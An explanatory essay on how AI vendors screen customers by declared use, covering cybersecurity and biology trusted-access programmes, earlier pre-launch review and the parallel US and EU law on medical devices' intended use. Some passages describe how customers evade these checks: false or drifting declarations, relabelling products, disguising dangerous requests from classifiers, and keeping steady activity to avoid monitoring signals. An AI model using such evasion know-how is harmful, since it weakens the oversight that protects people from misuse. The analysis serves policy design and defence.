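# Screening AI Customers by Their Declared Use

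## What a use declaration is and what it can do

A use declaration is a customer's statement to an AI vendor of how it will use the vendor's model. The vendor is the company that supplies access to the model, and the customer is the person or organisation that holds the account and agrees to the vendor's terms. The vendor uses the declaration, usually together with other evidence, to decide whether to grant, limit or refuse access.

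Ordinary customers accept the vendor's published rules and start work without writing a declaration. Vendors ask for a declaration mainly for dual-use work, where the same methods serve legitimate and harmful ends. The usual example is testing whether a software flaw can be exploited, since a defender and an attacker run much the same test. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the largest vendors, screened customers this way for cybersecurity work, and Anthropic had a second programme for the life sciences.

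### One application, from form to decision

The company Fintable passes its customers' bank data to tools such as Google Sheets. Its developers write their software with Claude, Anthropic's model. Anthropic runs safety classifiers on Claude, which are automated systems that flag or block prohibited requests, but they also stop a good deal of legitimate security work. In 2026 Fintable's founder, Isa Hasenko, applied to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program to have some of the blocks lifted. This is a trusted-access programme, which relaxes a model's restrictions for approved applicants.

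According to Fintable (2026), applicants had to verify their identity, show that they needed to do security research and had done it before, and accept that Anthropic would retain their data for monitoring. Fintable cited the bank data it holds as the reason it needed to do this research, and its developers' earlier security research at Google as its experience.

In its email *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2 September 2026), Anthropic lifted its default blocks on dual-use activities such as basic penetration testing, which means attacking a system with the owner's consent to find its weak points. The approval covered only one account identifier and "the use cases you described". Anthropic said it would monitor the account and could narrow or revoke the approval if activity fell outside those cases. Ransomware development and mass data theft stayed blocked regardless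 of the use declared.

Fintable's declared use is what Hasenko wrote on the form, true or not. Its approved use is the part of that description that Anthropic agreed to. Fintable then told its customers that they could now be sure its technology met the highest security standards. This reads too much into the letter, because Anthropic had decided only that Fintable could work with fewer blocks and had not certified its security.

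Anthropic has since reorganised the programme into three tiers. Applicants for every tier must still describe "what your team does and how you'll use Claude", according to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* guide. Anthropic aims to decide applications for the lowest tier within two days, and anyone it turns down can apply again after seven days. Reapplying lets an honest applicant supply a forgotten document, but it also lets a dishonest one try a better story. OpenAI's process is similar. According to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, an organisation applies, an outside firm verifies the business if OpenAI requests it, and OpenAI then checks eligibility and suitability before it decides.

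### Why the vendor does not already know

The same general-purpose model can draft contracts, repair code and tutor children, and the vendor cannot tell from the sale of access which of these the customer intends. Often the customer builds a product on the model and sells that product to others. The people who use it, called end users, may never deal with the vendor.

Some vendors acknowledge that they have limited information about how customers use their models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a study of what AI developers disclose, reports that IBM and Writer, which sell mainly to businesses, lack information from the companies deploying their models about how much those companies use them and for what purposes. OpenAI acknowledges in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it may see less of the user, the environment and the purpose of a request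 when customers reach its models through another firm's platform. Under zero data retention, the vendor keeps no record of requests and outputs, so it also has no history to consult.

A vendor can still set rules for people it knows nothing about by publishing an acceptable-use policy, a list of what its models may not be used for. The policy applies even if no one declares a use. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* covers everyone who submits inputs, including end users. It prohibits some uses outright, gives guidelines for particular products, such as those for minors, and attaches conditions to risky but permitted uses. If a customer uses Claude to recommend a medical treatment or decide on a loan, for example, a qualified person must review the recommendation, and the person affected must be told that AI produced it. Anthropic enforces the policy by monitoring, and it can warn, slow, suspend or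 cut off a user it suspects of a breach.

Many of these rules, however, depend on facts outside the text that the model receives. Anthropic forbids users to look for vulnerabilities in a system without the owner's authorisation but permits it with authorisation, and the request may be worded identically in both cases. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from someone patching software or from someone preparing to break into it. Similarly, the prompt does not show whether the customer has a qualified person reviewing medical recommendations.

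The vendor then has two ways to learn more. It can monitor the customer's use, which shows what the customer asks the model to do but often not why. It can also ask the customer about the work's purpose, authorisation and eventual recipient, though it will learn only what the customer chooses to say.

### Three jobs

A use declaration can do three jobs, and much confusion about whether declarations "work" comes from thinking of only one. The obvious job is sorting applicants before they get access. The vendor compares the declared use with its policy and accepts or rejects the applicant. It can err by rejecting a customer whose use is permitted (a false refusal) or by approving a customer whose real use is prohibited (a missed misuse).

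A use declaration sorts customers, binds them by contract, and records a baseline against which the vendor can judge later conduct. The application form for OpenAI's cybersecurity programme, now called Daybreak, does all three. Under the terms in *Request Trusted Access for Cyber*, the form sorts customers by requiring them to submit answers and receive approval before they can take part.

The customer then warrants that the answers are "true and correct in all respects", with no exception for honest mistakes. False or misleading answers are a material breach of the agreement. OpenAI can end access without a refund. If someone uses the customer's approved credentials in violation of the terms, the customer must cover what OpenAI owes third parties as a result. The usual limits on the customer's liability do not apply.

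To keep the baseline current, the customer must also report any material change to its answers. Silence about a change is a breach too.

Suppose a criminal group declares on such a form that it tests its clients' networks with their written consent, and the vendor believes it, so the declaration fails to screen the group out. A month later, the logs show the account probing hundreds of unrelated networks. If the vendor had only an acceptable-use policy, it would have to judge whether the networks' owners had agreed, and the customer would insist that they had. The declaration lets the vendor ask for the clients' names and consents, and withdraw access because the activity does not match the description. In its letter to Fintable, Anthropic reserves the right to withdraw access for activity outside the approved use cases, without having to show that anyone was harmed.

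A contract deters only a party that the vendor can find and that has something to lose, so an indemnity clause would not deter someone who signs through a shell company set up with a stolen passport. A declaration works as a baseline only if the vendor has records to compare with it, which is one reason Anthropic requires data retention from most members of its programme. The declaration must also be specific enough for those records to contradict it. "Security research" would fit almost any request from someone trying to break into networks.

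OpenAI writes in *Request Daybreak Access* that it does not expect identity and use-case information to prevent all misuse, and that it relies on this information alongside its other safeguards.

### How declared and real use come apart

There are four ways for the real use to differ from the declared one:

- A lie at the start: a ransomware group declares that it is a penetration-testing firm.
- A true but incomplete account: a company declares that it looks for flaws in widely used software, and leaves out that it sells them to the highest bidder.
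- Drift, a change in use after a declaration that was true when made: a firm with approval to audit its own code wins clients and begins to audit theirs.
- Misuse by the customer's own users: a firm sells a scanning tool built on the model, and a subscriber points it at a competitor's website.

Misdescription is the general term for a declaration that is false or misleading when the customer makes it. It includes both lies and incomplete accounts that mislead. It is often impossible to tell from the form whether an applicant left something out deliberately or because nobody asked. OpenAI's terms make misleading answers a breach without mentioning intent.

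The differences matter because each problem needs a different remedy. Better checks at the time of application can expose a lie, but they can't catch drift, because the declaration is still accurate then. An incomplete account may call for a better question more than a better investigation. When an end user is at fault, the customer may have been truthful throughout, so the vendor would learn nothing useful by investigating the customer's honesty.

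Onward supply, in which a customer passes model access or its results to its own customers, can involve both drift and misuse by end users. Anthropic handles it by requiring a separate application for each service or product for outsiders. Membership of its programme covers only a customer's work on its own code, products and infrastructure. Anthropic's programme guide, updated in October 2026, listed approval as not yet available for products whose users can prompt the model themselves. The auditing firm in the example above would therefore drift from its declared use, and breach its terms, as soon as it took its first client, even if every client consented and every audit did some good.

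### Judging a use and judging an identity

Vendors judge a customer's intended use by asking what the customer will do with the product, and judge identity by asking for a passport or a company registration number. Most programmes do both at once, and it is easy to mistake evidence about one for evidence about the other.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* mostly restricts what customers do with its products. It states that its rules do not categorically prohibit use by any industry or line of business, provided that the use itself complies. ConductAtlas, an automated service that tracks changes to companies' terms, lists this sentence among the revisions that took effect on 12 November 2026. On that principle, a weapons manufacturer may use Claude to write its payroll software, while even a children's charity may not use it to design a weapon. The policy also has some rules about identity. For example,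 a person whom Anthropic has banned may not return through somebody else's account, even for an innocent purpose.

The principle does not extend to the extra access offered through the Cyber Verification Program. The October 2026 version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* guide lists reasons for refusing an applicant, which include the nature of the applicant's work, whether Anthropic can confirm its identity, the legal environment it operates in, and who the work is ultimately for. Anthropic takes "a more cautious approach" to organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law-enforcement customers. This is consistent with the policy, which governs what anyone may do, because the programme covers only access beyond the default. But an applicant who has read only the policy's sentence about industries could reasonably be surprised by a refusal.

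OpenAI leans further towards identity. *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (Axios, 2026) describes a shift away from restricting what models can do and towards verifying who gets the most sensitive capabilities. OpenAI's announcement of the same date lists know-your-customer (KYC) checks among the objective criteria the company wants to use. KYC, first developed in banking, is the practice of checking who a customer is and why it wants a service. OpenAI also still lists the intended use case among the factors in its decisions.

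Identity is easier to verify than purpose. A passport is either genuine or not, and a vendor can automate much of the check, while a purpose is a claim about the future, which the customer may not yet know. But a verified identity is only indirect evidence of use, since a real security company can have a dishonest employee and an unknown hobbyist can have an excellent reason to test a home router. Identity checks help a declaration most directly by giving the vendor somebody to hold to the contract.

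### Google DeepMind's outline

OpenAI once reviewed developers' applications before launch, with a since-withdrawn form that asked for the primary use case. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, makes a more general proposal for how an AI developer might restrict a model with dangerous dual-use capabilities to vetted users and uses.

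The developer first writes a policy on which intended uses should get access, based on an analysis of how attackers might cause harm and of the costs and benefits of each use. It then asks the customer for a statement of intended use and reviews it. Shah and colleagues compare this to university review bodies, to which researchers submit protocols before starting dual-use experiments. After approval, the developer checks over time that the customer's queries match the stated use. A separate "user policy" covers identity and trustworthiness, through measures such as checking government-issued ID, lists of known terrorists and the customer's past queries.

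The university comparison makes the idea look somewhat better than it is, because a university reviews its own researchers and can enter their laboratories and controls their jobs. A vendor reviews strangers and may see none of their work except the requests that reach its servers.

The last step also needs more than the proposal provides. Shah and colleagues borrow their examples of warning signs from finance: connections from high-risk countries, more activity than the customer led the firm to expect, and a change in who owns the account. These signs can show that something about an account has changed, but not whether a particular query belongs to the use the customer declared. An impostor who kept to a steady volume of queries and connected from a low-risk country would trigger none of them. Shah and colleagues describe their approach as exploratory and access control for AI as an emerging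 area, and they report no trial of the review.

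## Deciding which customers must declare a use

Vendors have tried three ways of deciding which customers must declare a use. OpenAI once reviewed every product that developers built on its model before they could launch it. Anthropic collects a short form from most new customers on Amazon's cloud and lets them start at once. In their cybersecurity and life-science programmes, both companies question only customers who want help with dual-use work.

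| Design | Who declares | Usual wait | Main cost | What it can catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review before launch | Every developer with a product | About two business days | Reviewers' time, and delay for harmless products | Products that are openly prohibited or poorly protected against misuse |
| Form with immediate access | Most new customers | None | A few minutes per customer | Nothing at entry; later, a mismatch between the form and the real use |
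| Declaration for dual-use work | Customers who want a default block lifted | Two days to more than two weeks | Legitimate work blocked until approval | Applicants who cannot show a legitimate need |

### Review before launch

In June 2020 OpenAI began giving outside developers access to GPT-3, its language model at the time. They used it through an API, an interface that lets a developer's software send text to the model and receive text back. OpenAI admitted developers from a waitlist, and those who built a product had to pass a "production review" before releasing it.

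OpenAI said that by September 2020 its reviewers were asking whether the company supported the use case yet, how open-ended and risky the product was, how the developer planned to deal with misuse, and who the end users would be. Most of these questions concern the product's design more than the developer's intentions.

OpenAI gave particular weight to how open-ended a product was. An open-ended product lets people type any prompt and generate large amounts of text with little effort, which makes misuse easy. A developer could reduce the risk by having a person check the output, restricting who could use the product, filtering content, capping the length of inputs and outputs, monitoring use, or keeping the model to one topic. For example, a propagandist could do little with a tool that turns a list of a flat's features into an 80-word advertisement, whatever use he declared. Such limits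 do much less against a dishonest developer, who holds the access key and can send the model any text without going through the product.

On its pre-launch form, OpenAI asked for the primary use case, the end users, the maximum lengths of inputs and outputs, some example prompts and the developer's precautions. The developer also had to record a video of up to two minutes for each feature, showing the product handling several inputs, including at least one that was irrelevant or inappropriate. The video was a good requirement because faking a working filter on film is harder than falsely claiming to have one. But the developer chose the inputs and could remove the filter after approval. OpenAI typically replied within two business days with an approval, a request for more information or a refusal.

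Developers still found the outcome hard to predict. In the OpenAI forum thread *Successful Pre-launch Review Request examples*, a developer called jkane asked to see requests that had succeeded. An OpenAI employee replied that the review was mainly about safety, so the idea did not have to be original, and that a high-level summary of the system would do. Another developer pointed out that people might get round OpenAI's limits on products that summarise text by uploading the text as a document and asking the model questions about it. Reviewers who apply different rules to different categories of product have to expect developers to relabel a product to fit the category with looser rules.

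On 18 November 2021 OpenAI dropped the waitlist, saying that progress on its safeguards had made this possible (OpenAI, 2021). Developers in supported countries could now sign up and start experimenting immediately. OpenAI said that it still reviewed products before they went live, but a spammer who only wanted the text could generate it without submitting a product for review.

Four months later, OpenAI reported in *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) that it had stopped hundreds of actors trying to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes than it had planned for. Its guidelines and detection systems had initially focused on risks such as misleading political content and malware, but the real cases included spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies. OpenAI had also capped the length of generated text because it expected propagandists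 to want long articles. A pilot study then showed that the caps had little effect on policy violations, and OpenAI came to think that short posts might be the greater risk.

Reviewers ask about the dangers they have thought of, so some of this misuse would probably have passed even a careful review. OpenAI did not report how many of the hundreds had passed review, and some may never have submitted a product, so its account does not show how well the review worked. OpenAI believed that its overall approach, which also included usage limits and monitoring, had reduced harm compared with a more hands-off one.

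The staff time needed for review is easier to estimate. Tens of thousands of developers were using OpenAI's models by November 2021. If 30,000 of them each submitted one product a year and a reviewer spent half an hour on each, the reviews would take 15,000 hours a year. That is the work of about eight full-time reviewers, which a large company can afford. The larger burden fell on developers, who had to prepare a submission and wait, and most of them were probably doing nothing wrong.

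OpenAI ended the system in two steps, according to the changelog in its *Usage policies* (2025). From 25 October 2022, developers no longer had to wait for approval after submitting a product, as long as they complied with the policies. On 9 November, OpenAI stopped requiring them to register products and said it would look for violations using automated and manual methods.

OpenAI explained the October change only as a move to an "outcomes-based approach". It gave a fuller reason in November, which a developer copied into the forum thread *We no longer require you to register your applications with OpenAI*. The company believed the change would be "more effective at preventing misuse while reducing up-front friction for developers". Monitoring plausibly catches more misuse, since it can cover every request, while a review covers a product only once. But OpenAI gave no figures to support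 its belief.

### A form with immediate access

For the fifteen days between those two changes, OpenAI collected declarations but let developers launch as soon as they had completed its App Registration form, without waiting for a decision. OpenAI still asked for a short description and a video on the form. Developers also had to confirm that their product complied with the policy and attached an identifier for each end user to its requests.

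Anthropic's customers on Amazon Bedrock go through something similar. Bedrock is a service through which Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells access to models from many companies. Anthropic requires first-time customers there to describe their use, and AWS's *Request access to models* states that access follows "immediately after use case details are successfully submitted". The customer provides:

- its company name
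- its website, or for an individual without one, a portfolio, GitHub profile or project page
- its industry, with a second field for industries that are not on the list
- its intended users, who may be inside the company, outside it or both
- its use cases, in up to 8,192 characters, which is about three pages

AWS documents several exceptions:

- Customers who reach the models through "bedrock-mantle", one of the addresses to which software can send requests, do not need to fill in the form.
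- A form submitted from an organisation's main account also covers its other accounts.
- In regions that a customer has to opt into, it must submit the form again.
- In GovCloud, AWS's separate cloud for US government work, the customer gets access or a refusal depending on its answers.

Outside GovCloud, anyone willing to write a plausible paragraph can get past the form. Submitting a false declaration can also be quick, because AWS lets customers submit the form through software and provides sample code.

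The vendor can still use the form as a baseline to compare with the logs. The form could also clear an innocent customer quickly, because a burst of questions about toxins is less alarming from an account that declared itself a poison-control centre. The vendor also learns roughly what its customers do.

The exceptions reduce this value. A bank might declare on its main account that it summarises customer calls, and another department could then build a credit-scoring tool under the same declaration without anyone having lied. Because of the bedrock-mantle route, the vendor also cannot treat a missing declaration as suspicious. Somebody also has to make the comparison, and Anthropic says in its guide to the Cyber Verification Program that Bedrock does not yet support human review of automated safety flags. If nobody can consult the form when a flag appears, it is of little use, since nobody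 judges it beforehand.

### Asking only about dual-use work

Under the third design, the vendor blocks certain work by default and asks for a declaration only from customers who want the block lifted. According to Anthropic's July 2026 guide, *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, customers could apply for an exemption only for work with a defensive use, such as exploiting a software flaw, and not for ransomware.

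The overlap between harmful and legitimate work is especially wide in biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) points out that scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it, and that they developed the blood-pressure drug captopril from toxic components of snake venom. Anthropic released its Claude Fable 5 model with a block on almost all biology questions, which were sent to a less capable model instead. In August 2026 it narrowed the block, which cut these diversions by about 85% in its tests. Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked, so professional biology researchers still could not use Fable 5 for their work. By September, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the first participants had joined a Life Sciences Verification Program developed with the US government.

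OpenAI's cyber programme is Daybreak. For biology, OpenAI offers two routes to its models. *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* covers the general models, and *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes the route to a specialised family. An older scheme, the *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, was for select institutions that already had service agreements. The models could give those institutions more detail on dual-use topics, but OpenAI still blocked anything associated with weapons.

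In late 2026 the two companies drew the lines as follows:

| Programme | Open without approval | Needs approval | Barred even with approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program | Code review, patching known flaws, finding flaws in one's own source code, sorting security alerts | *Defense Access*: malware analysis, incident response, confirming vulnerabilities. *Red Team Access*: authorised penetration testing, exploit development. *Specialized Access*: testing critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques | Mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage, extortion, election interference, requests with stated malicious intent |
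| OpenAI, Daybreak | Threat modelling, secure code review, patching | *Blue*: malware analysis, incident response, vulnerability triage. *Red*: advanced security assessments, controlled vulnerability research | Malicious or unauthorised activity, access for outside customers |
| Anthropic, Life Sciences Verification Program | Questions about health, lab results and biology education; many clinical tasks | Professional research and development | Work that Anthropic's other safeguards block |
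| OpenAI, biology access and GPT-Rosalind | Rosalind Workbench, a set of research tools, without the specialised model | *Biology Research*: approved research on general models. *Rosalind Discovery*: everyday scientific work. *Rosalind Research*: frontier biology | Work beyond the approved research, access for outside users |

Anthropic's cyber tiers cover its Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models, including the latest, Claude Mythos 5.2. Individuals can apply only for Defense Access, while organisations can apply for Red Team Access for up to 75 users and Specialized Access for up to 25. Anthropic aims to decide Red Team applications within two weeks but warns that high demand is causing delays. It sets no target for Specialized Access because it reviews each organisation in depth with the US government. While an application is pending, Anthropic gives the applicant access to any lower tier they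 qualify for.

OpenAI likewise offers individuals only Daybreak Blue, with some exceptions. It also requires more approval for stronger models. Blue reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol, but the newer GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol keep their standard safeguards unless the customer has Red. GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised security model, requires a separate approval on top of Red.

How much a customer gains by lying about their use depends heavily on the access tier. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often the company's models complied with requests for advanced techniques, such as linking several exploits together or bypassing a login. The general model GPT-5.6 Sol complied with 1.5% of the requests under standard safeguards and 2.0% under Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available only under Red, complied with 95.0%. Thieves as well as testers could use one of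 the requested tools, which gets round the Mac's password store and decrypts cookies saved by the Chrome browser. On this evidence, Red would have given an impostor nearly all of these techniques, while Blue would have added almost nothing to standard access, so it makes sense for the vendor to focus most of its scrutiny on Red.

Tiers also catch some changes of use. A security team with Defense Access that moves into exploit development will run into the block again and have to apply for the higher tier. But a penetration tester who turns to crime won't run into a new block, because they need no new capability.

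Another gap in the design is that people who never apply make no declaration and may try to disguise a dangerous task as an ordinary one. Anthropic writes that sophisticated actors know how to do this in biology. The vendor therefore has to guard against both lies to the reviewer and attempts to fool the safety classifier. A stricter classifier stops more disguised requests but also sends more honest customers to the application form.

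Another drawback of selective access is the power it gives AI companies. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that it lets them help decide which defenders can use the most advanced tools. A security firm that gets Red Team Access has an advantage over a competitor still waiting for a decision, even if the competitor's staff are just as good. Reviewing everyone would be slower, and collecting a form from everyone would be weaker, but neither would create this privileged group.

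Vendors can apply the same design to sensitive uses as well as dangerous capabilities. Microsoft has done so for face recognition since June 2022, under a policy it calls Limited Access. New customers must register their use and get Microsoft's approval before using its Azure cloud service to identify people by their faces. Existing customers had a year to apply. Microsoft bars US police departments from using the recognition service, but it left functions that only detect a face in an image open to everyone. It also ended general access to features meant to infer a person's emotions, gender or age, instead of offering them to approved customers.

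OpenAI's general rules also include some requirements of this kind. Its October 2025 policy prohibited national security and intelligence uses without the company's review and approval. According to OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026), the policy now also sets approval requirements for law enforcement uses and for "model-access intermediaries".

### Choosing whom to ask

*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US non-profit, combines risk levels, access tiers and checks on users' legitimacy. A vendor can turn similar ideas into a decision rule for any kind of use by asking three questions in order.

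1. **Do honest customers need this?** If almost none do, the vendor should block it for everyone. Asking for a declaration would only invite lies, since there is hardly any true answer that would justify access. Writing ransomware belongs here. If many honest customers need it, the vendor should go on to the next question.
2. **How much harm could one dishonest customer do?** If the likely harm is small, the vendor should leave the use open and rely on monitoring, perhaps with an unreviewed form. If it is severe, the vendor should require a declaration before access.
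3. **Could the vendor discover a false declaration in time to prevent the harm?** If so, it can approve applicants quickly and compare their later requests with what they declared. If not, it needs much stronger evidence before access, or should offer something narrower than direct use of the model.

Whether every customer should have to declare a use depends heavily on how much harm a malicious customer could do. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one customer in a thousand is malicious, that the declaration stops only one in ten of those, and that preparing it and waiting cost each honest customer $200. The vendor then has to question about 10,000 customers to stop one malicious customer, at a total cost of about $2 million. Asking everyone is worthwhile only if that customer would do more than $2 million of harm that monitoring alone would not prevent. A declaration that most liars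 get past can therefore still be worth requiring when the harm is very large, but it is a poor way to deal with ordinary spam. If the vendor asks only the customers who run into a dual-use block, far fewer honest people bear the cost.

The third question distinguishes between cases that look equally dangerous. A penetration tester sends the model many requests about particular systems, and if those systems don't fit the declaration, the vendor can ask the tester for proof of the owners' consent. A biologist may need only a few answers and then do the rest in a laboratory, where the vendor sees nothing. Strict review before access is therefore easier to justify in virology than in most security testing. Zero data retention makes later checks harder in any field.

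Where later checks are weak, the vendor may be able to limit what the customer receives. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the risk is much lower if people can get only a specific output, such as a patch or a security alert, and cannot steer the model themselves. Anthropic therefore put Mythos 5 into Claude Security, a tool that scans a business customer's code and returns a list of flaws with suggested fixes. OpenAI's reviewers applied a similar idea in 2020 when they favoured constrained products over open-ended ones. A narrow product can remove the need for many customers to declare a use, but it does not help customers who need to direct the model in their work.

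The answers also change as models and safeguards improve, so a vendor should repeat the exercise at each release. In September 2026 Anthropic began letting everyone use Fable 5.1 to find software vulnerabilities, which it had blocked on Fable 5, but it kept the block on writing exploits for them. The wider access and more precise safeguards together cut interruptions per session by about 60% for users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

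## Writing a declaration that can be checked

Once a vendor has decided whom to ask, it needs answers specific enough for later evidence to contradict. A firm that declares "brand monitoring on social media" could use the model to count complaints about its coffee machines or to keep files on its critics, and the declaration would cover both. Vendors' current forms mostly let applicants decide how much detail to give.

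Medical device regulators have dealt with a similar problem for decades, because a product's purpose often determines which rules apply to it. For example, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has no authority over industrial silicone, but it can regulate liquid silicone that a clinic injects to enlarge people's buttocks. The FDA therefore needs a way to decide what a product is for, and some sellers have a reason to mislead it.

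### How US law decides what a product is for

The US rule on devices is in the eCFR's *Meaning of intended uses* (2021), part of the government's online collection of federal regulations. A product's intended uses depend on the "objective intent" of the people legally responsible for its labelling, or of their representatives. "Objective" here means that regulators infer the intent from evidence and do not have to prove what anyone privately thought. The evidence can include:

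- what these people express, in labels, advertisements and other oral or written statements
- the product's design or composition
- the circumstances of its distribution, which can include the seller's knowledge that people use it for a purpose that it neither labels nor advertises

A product's intended use can change after the manufacturer sells it. If a distributor intends it for a different use, the distributor has to supply adequate labelling for that use. The same issue arises when a customer supplies an AI model to others.

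The FDA added the words "design or composition" in 2021. When it published the change in the Federal Register (2021), it gave the example of a stent, a small tube that holds open a passage in the body. If the stent's size suits a different use from the one the firm claims, the size is evidence of the firm's real intent. A product's name can be evidence too, and the FDA suggested that "CardioCalm" would imply an effect on the heart.

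Some companies objected that this would discourage them from designing products with several uses. The FDA replied that it had long considered design without holding back innovation. It pointed to medical software with a locked function. The FDA may leave such a function out of its review, but the firm must get any necessary authorisation before unlocking it. An AI vendor's default block on dual-use work has a similar advantage, because customers do not have to justify a capability they cannot use.

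### Looking past the label

Other companies wanted the FDA to consider only promotional claims. The FDA refused, because sellers could then escape regulation by making no claims or false ones. The Federal Register notice describes several sellers who tried this.

The Last Place on Earth, a shop in Duluth, Minnesota, sold synthetic drugs, including synthetic marijuana. It labelled them as incense, potpourri or bath salts and as "not for human consumption". The defendants knew that customers bought the products to consume. Judged by the labels alone, the products would not have been drugs, but the judge told the jury to ask what a reasonable person would conclude about the seller's intent from all the relevant information, whatever the seller had claimed. The jury convicted all the defendants of distributing misbranded drugs.

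In a 1992 case in Puerto Rico, a court inferred a manufacturer's intent from its customer and its materials. The US government wanted to condemn surgeons' gloves that the manufacturer had stored in a rodent-infested building. The manufacturer argued that it did not intend the gloves for medical procedures. The court found the evidence of medical intent overwhelming, because the manufacturer's only customer bought gloves solely for medical use and the cornstarch stored with the gloves was a type used only with medical gloves.

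In both cases the court could compare the seller's account with facts that did not depend on the seller's word. An AI vendor can word its questions so that customers' answers can be checked in the same way. For example, the vendor can compare the answer "we will send only posts that contain our product names" with the requests the customer actually sends, while an answer like "brand monitoring" rules out almost nothing.

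Saying nothing may not help a seller either. In a case about people selling balloons of laughing gas in the car park of a rock concert, the court reasoned that the lack of any label might strengthen the evidence that they were selling it as a drug. An AI vendor should be slower to hold a vague form against an applicant, since many honest applicants write as little as they can. The vendor can send the form back with a more specific question.

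### How much a seller's knowledge counts

The most disputed part of the US rule concerned what a manufacturer knows about its buyers. Under the older text, a manufacturer that knew buyers would use a device for another purpose had to label it adequately for that purpose. The FDA proposed changes in 2015. According to *The 6-Year Saga Finally Ends*, an FDA Law Blog post by lawyers in the field, the 2017 final rule kept the knowledge provision and arguably strengthened it, which "set off a firestorm". The FDA delayed that rule after a petition, proposed another in 2020 and finished it in August 2021.

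The 2021 rule protects a firm whose device is already legally on the market for at least one use. The FDA will not conclude that the firm intends an unapproved use "based solely on" the firm's knowledge that healthcare providers use the device that way. Doctors often have good reasons for such uses, and the FDA generally tries not to interfere with their professional judgement.

The word "solely" lets the FDA consider a firm's knowledge alongside other evidence. One commenter asked the FDA to delete the word because of this implication, and the FDA kept it for the same reason. For example, a firm may know that surgeons put its stent in blood vessels, although the FDA approved it only for other parts of the body. That knowledge alone would not show that the firm intends this use. But if the firm also gave the stent a coating known to affect the calcification of blood vessels, the FDA could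 consider both facts together.

The protection does not cover products with no approved medical use, so the Duluth shop could not have relied on it even if its customers had been doctors.

The FDA said that the 2021 rule described its existing practice and did not change it. The rule leaves much to judgement, because the FDA weighs all the evidence case by case and sometimes treats a single item as decisive. This makes evasion harder but the outcome less predictable for an honest manufacturer with an unusual product.

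### The European definition

EU law relies more heavily on the manufacturer's own statements. *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017) defines a device's "intended purpose" by what the manufacturer says the device is for in its labels, instructions, sales material and other statements. The definition also refers to what the manufacturer specifies in its clinical evaluation, the assessment of evidence about the device's safety and performance.

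Every item on that list comes from the manufacturer. The definition leaves out the circumstances of sale and what buyers do with the device, both of which can count as evidence under the US rule.

A manufacturer still cannot establish a product's intended use through a careful label alone, because its sales material counts too. If the instructions describe a wristband as a fitness tracker but the advertisements promise that it will detect heart disease, the manufacturer has contradicted itself. If its statements are consistent and it merely knows that clinics use the wristband for diagnosis, the EU definition gives a regulator weaker grounds to act than the US one.

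AI vendors can check that an applicant's form, website and product description are consistent, as the EU definition suggests. They can also compare the form with the customer's later requests, which is closer to the American approach.

### Products for research use only

In another case in the Federal Register, a man sold human growth hormone, steroids and the active ingredients of drugs such as Viagra through a website that described them as "for research only". A jury convicted him of all 23 violations he was charged with.

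The phrase also has a legitimate use on products that test samples from the human body. One laboratory can use a chemical test to look for a gene linked to a disease, and another can use the same test to tell patients whether they carry the gene. If the manufacturer intends the test only for research, it can label it "For Research Use Only" and avoid most of the rules for medical devices. But doctors may then treat patients based on a test that nobody has shown to be accurate.

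The FDA's draft guidance *Commercially Distributed In Vitro Diagnostic Products Labeled for Research Use Only* (2011) advised a manufacturer that learned that a laboratory was using its product clinically to "halt such sales" or comply with the device rules. The final version, *Distribution of In Vitro Diagnostic Products Labeled for Research Use Only* (2013), dropped this advice.

| Situation | 2011 draft | 2013 final text |
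|---|---|---|
| The manufacturer learns that a laboratory uses the product clinically | It should stop selling to that laboratory or meet the device rules | No instruction to stop selling |
| The manufacturer sells to clinical laboratories | Counts against the label if it knows, or has reason to know, of the clinical use and supports it | Counts against the label if it seeks their business, for example through routine sales calls to laboratories that do no research |
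| The manufacturer helps a laboratory validate a clinical test | Counts against the label | Counts against the label |
| Buyers certify that they will respect the label | Not mentioned | One factor, which does not relieve the manufacturer of its own responsibilities |

The industry had objected strongly to the draft. The FDA Law Blog wrote that making a manufacturer drop a customer for using a product outside its labelling "may be unprecedented", and complained that the manufacturer had no chance to warn the customer first. Mullen and Gibbs (2013), in *CDRH Issues Final Guidance on Research Use Only and Investigational Use Only*, acknowledged that most of the draft's restrictions matched what many companies already did, but thought some would have cut sales substantially. According to the law firm Epstein Becker Green, the draft troubled diagnostics companies because it seemed to make them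 police their laboratory customers. In August 2013, a member of Congress introduced a bill to limit the FDA's power to block such sales, according to RAPS (2013), a professional society for regulatory specialists.

The final guidance, which is not binding, focuses on what the manufacturer does to encourage clinical use. This is easier on a manufacturer that learns by chance what a buyer is doing, but also on one that would rather not find out.

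The passage on certification is the most useful part for AI vendors. A buyer's promise to use a test only for research is in effect a use declaration, and the FDA gives it some weight but does not treat it as decisive. If the seller's staff regularly help hospitals diagnose patients with the test, signed promises from buyers will not make it a research product. An AI vendor should likewise give little weight to a ticked box saying "I will not use this for surveillance" when everything else about the application suggests surveillance.

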